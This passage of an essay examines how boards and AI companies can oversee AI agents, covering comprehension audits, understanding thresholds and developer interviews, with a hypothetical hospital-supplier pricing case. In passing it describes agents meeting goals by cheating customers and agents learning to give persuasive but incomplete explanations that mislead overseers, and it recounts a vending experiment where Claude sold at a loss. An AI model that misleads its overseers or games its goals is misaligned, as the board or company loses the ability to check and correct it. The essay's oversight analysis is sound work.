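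The more general levels take less time because they leave things out. A director who endorses the rule "prices should cover the cost of supply" has authorized every price the rule permits, but she hasn't endorsed each one, because she hasn't seen them and doesn't know what else they have in common. She may have to answer for a price that she would have objected to had she seen it.

Using several levels together closes some of the gaps. Rules can stop the syringe deal and the thousand small contracts. They would probably miss the rural prices, but a board that asks whether the firm is serving its purpose might think to compare regions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar division of work. Some people correct single outputs as they appear, others study totals over days or weeks and redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts.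 The people who study totals should check fairness between groups, because no individual decision would reveal a problem.

Purposes are the easiest thing to endorse, but also the easiest to satisfy in the wrong way. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude was supposed to stock what employees wanted and make a profit. It found some products people liked, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the machine lost money. Anyone could tell from the profit or loss at the end of the month that Claude had failed. But if Claude had made a profit by cheating its customers, someone looking only at that figure would have thought it had succeeded.

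### The least a person must understand

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum that they call the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. It is the least understanding a person needs, in a particular role, to keep three abilities while AI does much of the work:

- *Verification:* finding errors in an output that sounds right.
- *Reconstruction:* rebuilding the reasoning behind it, including assumptions and trade-offs, under time pressure and without an AI summary.
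- *Boundary awareness:* noticing that evidence is missing, or that a case is outside the system's limits, and stopping or asking for help.

Strength in one ability can't make up for the lack of another. A pricing manager who can spot a wrong freight charge but can't explain how freight affects rural prices would be below the threshold. People don't have to do the work by hand to meet the threshold. A doctor may rely on AI for diagnoses as long as she can still list the plausible alternatives and notice when the evidence contradicts the AI's answer.

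Lin and colleagues want organizations to test these abilities without AI help, because someone who follows an explanation may be unable to produce the reasoning herself. They also warn against "explanation theater", meaning explanations that persuade readers but give them nothing to check.

Their position paper reports no experiment that locates the threshold, so it is only a concept so far. There is some evidence that relying on AI weakens understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which AI help left developers with a poorer grasp of a programming library they were learning. Lin and colleagues make the stronger claim that oversight often collapses at some point instead of declining gradually. They argue that AI normally fills the gaps in people's understanding, so the loss becomes visible only when something unusual happens. That would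 explain why failures look sudden, but they would also look sudden if understanding had declined steadily for years.

If people can't reach the threshold, Lin and colleagues would have the organization redesign the work, change the human role (by adding a second reviewer, for example), or give responsibility to people who can understand the work. They think a person's responsibility should be proportional to what that person can check and change. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that bad oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

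### An oral examination about AI-made work

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a minimum into a procedure for AI companies, the *comprehension audit*. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, choose a *contribution*, a piece of research or development that changes the company's products or beliefs and for which someone is accountable. It could be an experiment, a new dataset or the output of hundreds of agent runs. The person who directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did.

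The auditors first study the contribution without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting with too little notice for anyone to learn what they should already know. The meeting resembles a thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or answer questions. They have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, and the auditors look for evidence that the contributors knew this when they approved the work.

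The depth of understanding they must show depends on the subject:

- *Deep understanding* of the architecture and design, the behavior of the software, and the process that led to it.
- *Familiarity* with the key findings and the analysis of results.
- *Limited understanding* of the internals of AI models and the root causes of their behavior.

No single person has to know everything, but at least one contributor must be able to answer for each important aspect. Large human firms divide understanding in a similar way. If the hospital supplier audited the managers who direct its pricing agents, the directors would again have people they could question. But an audit covers one contribution at a time, and the rural prices might result from a combination of forty contributions, each understood perfectly by a different manager.

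There are three grades. A *pass* requires adequate understanding of everything examined. A *conditional pass* allows a gap in a less important area, or one left by a departing colleague, and sets a deadline for closing it. A single critical gap results in a *failure*. The company must then pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the contributors show that they understand it. A unit that fails repeatedly temporarily loses the right to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Contributors can appeal, and the company may not punish them individually for failing.

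The paper includes two fictional cases, which an AI model drafted and the researchers edited. In one, a team has built software that tests versions of an AI model and automatically promotes the best. The team's leader says the software excludes runs that stop early, but the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails, although it explained the overall design well and someone had reviewed every code change.

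In the other case, an engineer repeated a test after an odd result and reported only the second run. When questioned, the engineer can't justify discarding the first. The team still passes because it knows what it did and can reason about it. The auditors address the poor judgment with recommendations.

A bad decision can therefore pass an audit. A manager would do very well in the audit if they knew exactly how the firm charges more to hospitals that have nowhere else to buy. The audit would show that somebody understands the prices, but the directors would still have to hear the explanation and decide whether they endorse the prices.

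The exemption for model internals also matters to a board. Contributors don't have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry as a whole understands, because otherwise everyone would fail. A pricing manager could pass by explaining what data the agents receive, what limits they work under and how the firm tests them, even if she had no idea why they chose one price over another within those limits.

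### What seventeen audits can show

If a fraction *p* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues use this to work out how many audits a company needs:

| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
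| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

When a quarter of contributions would fail, the chance that 17 audits all miss them is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8 percent.

The figures are based on auditors choosing at random and failures being independent. Suppose a quarter of the teams understand nothing they approve, and the rest understand everything. Auditing 17 contributions drawn at random from the whole company would still find a failure about as often as in the table. But if all 17 came from one randomly chosen team, the chance of finding a failure would be only 25 percent. If they came from four randomly chosen teams, it would be 68 percent. The figures are also based on auditors recognizing every failure they examine, but this matters less. If contributors bluffed their way through one failure in five, 17 audits would still have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one.

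Even if all 17 audits pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Random audits are also likely to miss a single harmful contribution. If a firm makes 1,000 contributions a quarter, 17 audits have only a 1.7 percent chance of including it. So Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose some cases because of warning signs, and others at random to measure trends.

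No company has tried these audits. The researchers propose a pilot of 22 audits, with two auditors working full-time for three months, or about 1,000 auditor hours in total and 45 per audit. They acknowledge that the grading is immature, and that if the pilot found few gaps, this could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits missed gaps. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access might also judge it too leniently.

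### How developers oversee their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers, held in July and August 2025, about how they supervised coding agents. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The sample included 12 developers from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk.

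The developers set instructions and limits beforehand, planned tasks with the agent, rarely watched it work, and reviewed the results. Most never chose to look at the agent's reasoning, and those who did skimmed it. The developers put more effort into dividing large jobs into small ones they could test separately, which kept each piece simple enough for them to follow.

The developers also took shortcuts when reviewing. Many assumed that the agent had done what its plan described, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But an agent can depart from its plan, and tests, like a board's rules, cover only what somebody thought to include. One developer spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because the agent had written the code.

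Another developer approved every line in serious projects because colleagues in meetings would rely on them to know how the code worked. Other developers let agents run freely on prototypes. Expecting questions seems to make people check more, and Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment on automation that found the same. They expect audits to have this effect even on work that auditors never select.

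The study is small, it relies on what people said they did, and the interviews are more than a year old. The researchers suspect that developers felt little need to watch the agents because they gave them short, simple tasks. That reason would not apply to agents that work for days.

Bodkin and colleagues found that review comments fell in open-source AI projects, which suggests that skimming has become more common. By June 2026, comments per line had fallen to 46 percent of their early-2024 rate for code changes with no detectable AI use, and to 36 percent for changes with detectable AI use. Yet about 80 percent of the changes without detectable AI use still had a human reviewer, much as before.

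### When people could not follow the reasons

All these developers could have understood the code with enough time. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a case in which extra time wouldn't help. An AI system far more capable than any person has a limited role in government, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. The core of the argument is this:

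1. People can accept an authority as legitimate only if they can follow its justifications, hold it to account only if they can evaluate its performance, and escape domination only if they can contest its decisions.
2. All of this requires *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern.
3. A system with radically greater abilities lacks that similarity.
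4. These safeguards therefore fail, and they fail together.

Rost separates *opacity*, in which people lack access to the reasoning, from *incomprehensibility*, in which they couldn't follow it even with full access. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. COMPAS was opaque because its developer claimed its workings as a trade secret. The model itself was simple, so people could have understood it if the developer had disclosed how it worked.

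Central banks show how the safeguards work when the gap in expertise is modest. Legislators with economists on their staff can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. For example, three independent checks that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together in one case in 1,000. If all three depended on one ability that the overseers lack 10 percent of the time, they would all fail in one case in ten.

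Step 1 is open to dispute. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and that people can judge whether it does from its record, without understanding its reasoning. Rost considers this the most promising route, but points out that a very capable system could influence the measures by which people judge it, and could change the world so much that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. In the hospital supplier example, hospitals can report for themselves whether syringes arrived on time, but it is much harder to know whether prices would have been lower under different agents. Rost likewise suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

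Steps 2 and 3 also need more support than Rost gives them. A system can outperform people by considering more options, and people may easily follow the reasons for the option it finds. Rost expects incomprehensible reasoning because a system limited to reasoning people can follow would lose its advantage. That is true only if the advantage comes from the kind of reasoning and not from speed or volume, which were the main obstacles for the July investigators.

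The conclusion also depends heavily on a definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when it leaves overseers too weak to sustain the safeguards, so the safeguards unsurprisingly fail under a radical gap. Which real organizations have reached that point remains an open question. Rost answers a related objection, that a test built from democratic theory was bound to reject a superhuman authority, by showing that existing institutions get mixed results on the test. This shows that the test can tell ordinary institutions apart, but it doesn't fix the problem with the definition.

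A board can also switch off its agents, a power citizens lack over a government. Still, in both cases, knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to decide, a point Rost borrows from the political philosopher David Estlund. If the agents' pricing plan is better than anything the directors could devise, the directors have a reason to consider it, but that doesn't mean they have endorsed it.

### Counting what nobody understands as not endorsed

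A board could adopt a default rule that conduct counts as not endorsed if no actual director can be brought to understand it. The board might still learn to accept the conduct later, but until then the agents would not be allowed to treat silence or formal approval as consent.

The rule needs a limit on how much teaching a director can receive in order to understand something. A century of lessons would turn the actual director into the enhanced one. The board might allow two days of explanation and questions, which would rule out the most distant of Yudkowsky's extrapolations. The figure is arbitrary, but the directors can choose it themselves and change it if it works badly.

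The rule should also apply to the description the board is asked to endorse. Directors don't need to follow the negotiations to endorse only the firm's compliance with a cap on purchases, but they would need to understand more if the agents wanted approval for the whole purchasing strategy.

The best argument for the rule is that it puts the work of explaining on the firm. Without it, agents whose conduct is hard to understand face fewer objections than agents whose conduct is clear. The rule also spares the board from choosing an idealization, and keeps people practicing the abilities that Lin and colleagues want to preserve. It resembles Shemmer's constraint on advisers, but requires a justification that an actual director can follow, whereas Shemmer accepts one that someone the director could reasonably trust can follow.

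Limiting the organization this way could forfeit large benefits. Suppose the directors cannot understand 100 of the agents' proposals, of which 95 would each gain the firm $10,000 and five would do harm. Blocking all of them gives up $950,000, so the rule pays only if the harmful ones would cost more than $190,000 each on average. The directors can't know these figures for proposals they don't understand, but they can often cap the damage. They need to understand much less to approve a trial in two hospitals that the firm can cancel within a week than to approve a five-year contract.

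The rule also limits how much the firm can do. If 100 managers have 500 hours each in a quarter, and understanding a contribution takes 20 hours, they can understand 2,500 contributions. If the agents can make 10,000, the other 7,500 have to wait, and faster agents only lengthen the queue. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes.

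A competitor without the rule would have no such queue. Bodkin and colleagues recognize that companies may weaken comprehension audits to stay ahead, and think common standards backed by outside mandates would be the strongest protection. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing whether the staff understand their work. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can understand what those systems can and can't do. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the high-risk duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. They add that agents don't automatically count as high-risk and that the Act's approach to oversight suits autonomous agents poorly.

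Another danger is that the rule rewards explanations people accept, whether or not they are true. In the earlier example, "Rural hospitals pay more because delivery costs more" is easy to understand, but it explains only 6 points of the 9-point gap and leaves out the 3 that came from charging more where hospitals had no alternative. If the firm trained its agents to win approval, they could learn to produce explanations like this one without intending to deceive, and a director who heard it would believe she understood the prices.

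She could test her understanding by using the explanation to predict something she hasn't seen. If delivery costs alone determined the prices, two hospitals equally expensive to reach should pay the same. She could choose 20 such pairs herself, write down her predictions and have someone outside the firm collect the prices from the hospitals. Her predictions would be wrong wherever only one hospital in a pair had a second supplier nearby, and the board would then know that it had not yet understood the prices. The test fails if the two hospitals in every pair have the same number of suppliers, so it is better for her to draw the pairs at random than to choose ones she knows.

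A board that refuses to endorse conduct must also decide what the firm should do in the meantime. If the agents already run deliveries in a way nobody understands, stopping them could leave hospitals without syringes. A board that adopts the rule needs a fallback its directors understand, such as last year's price list and a human dispatcher, and must keep it working while the agents are doing well.
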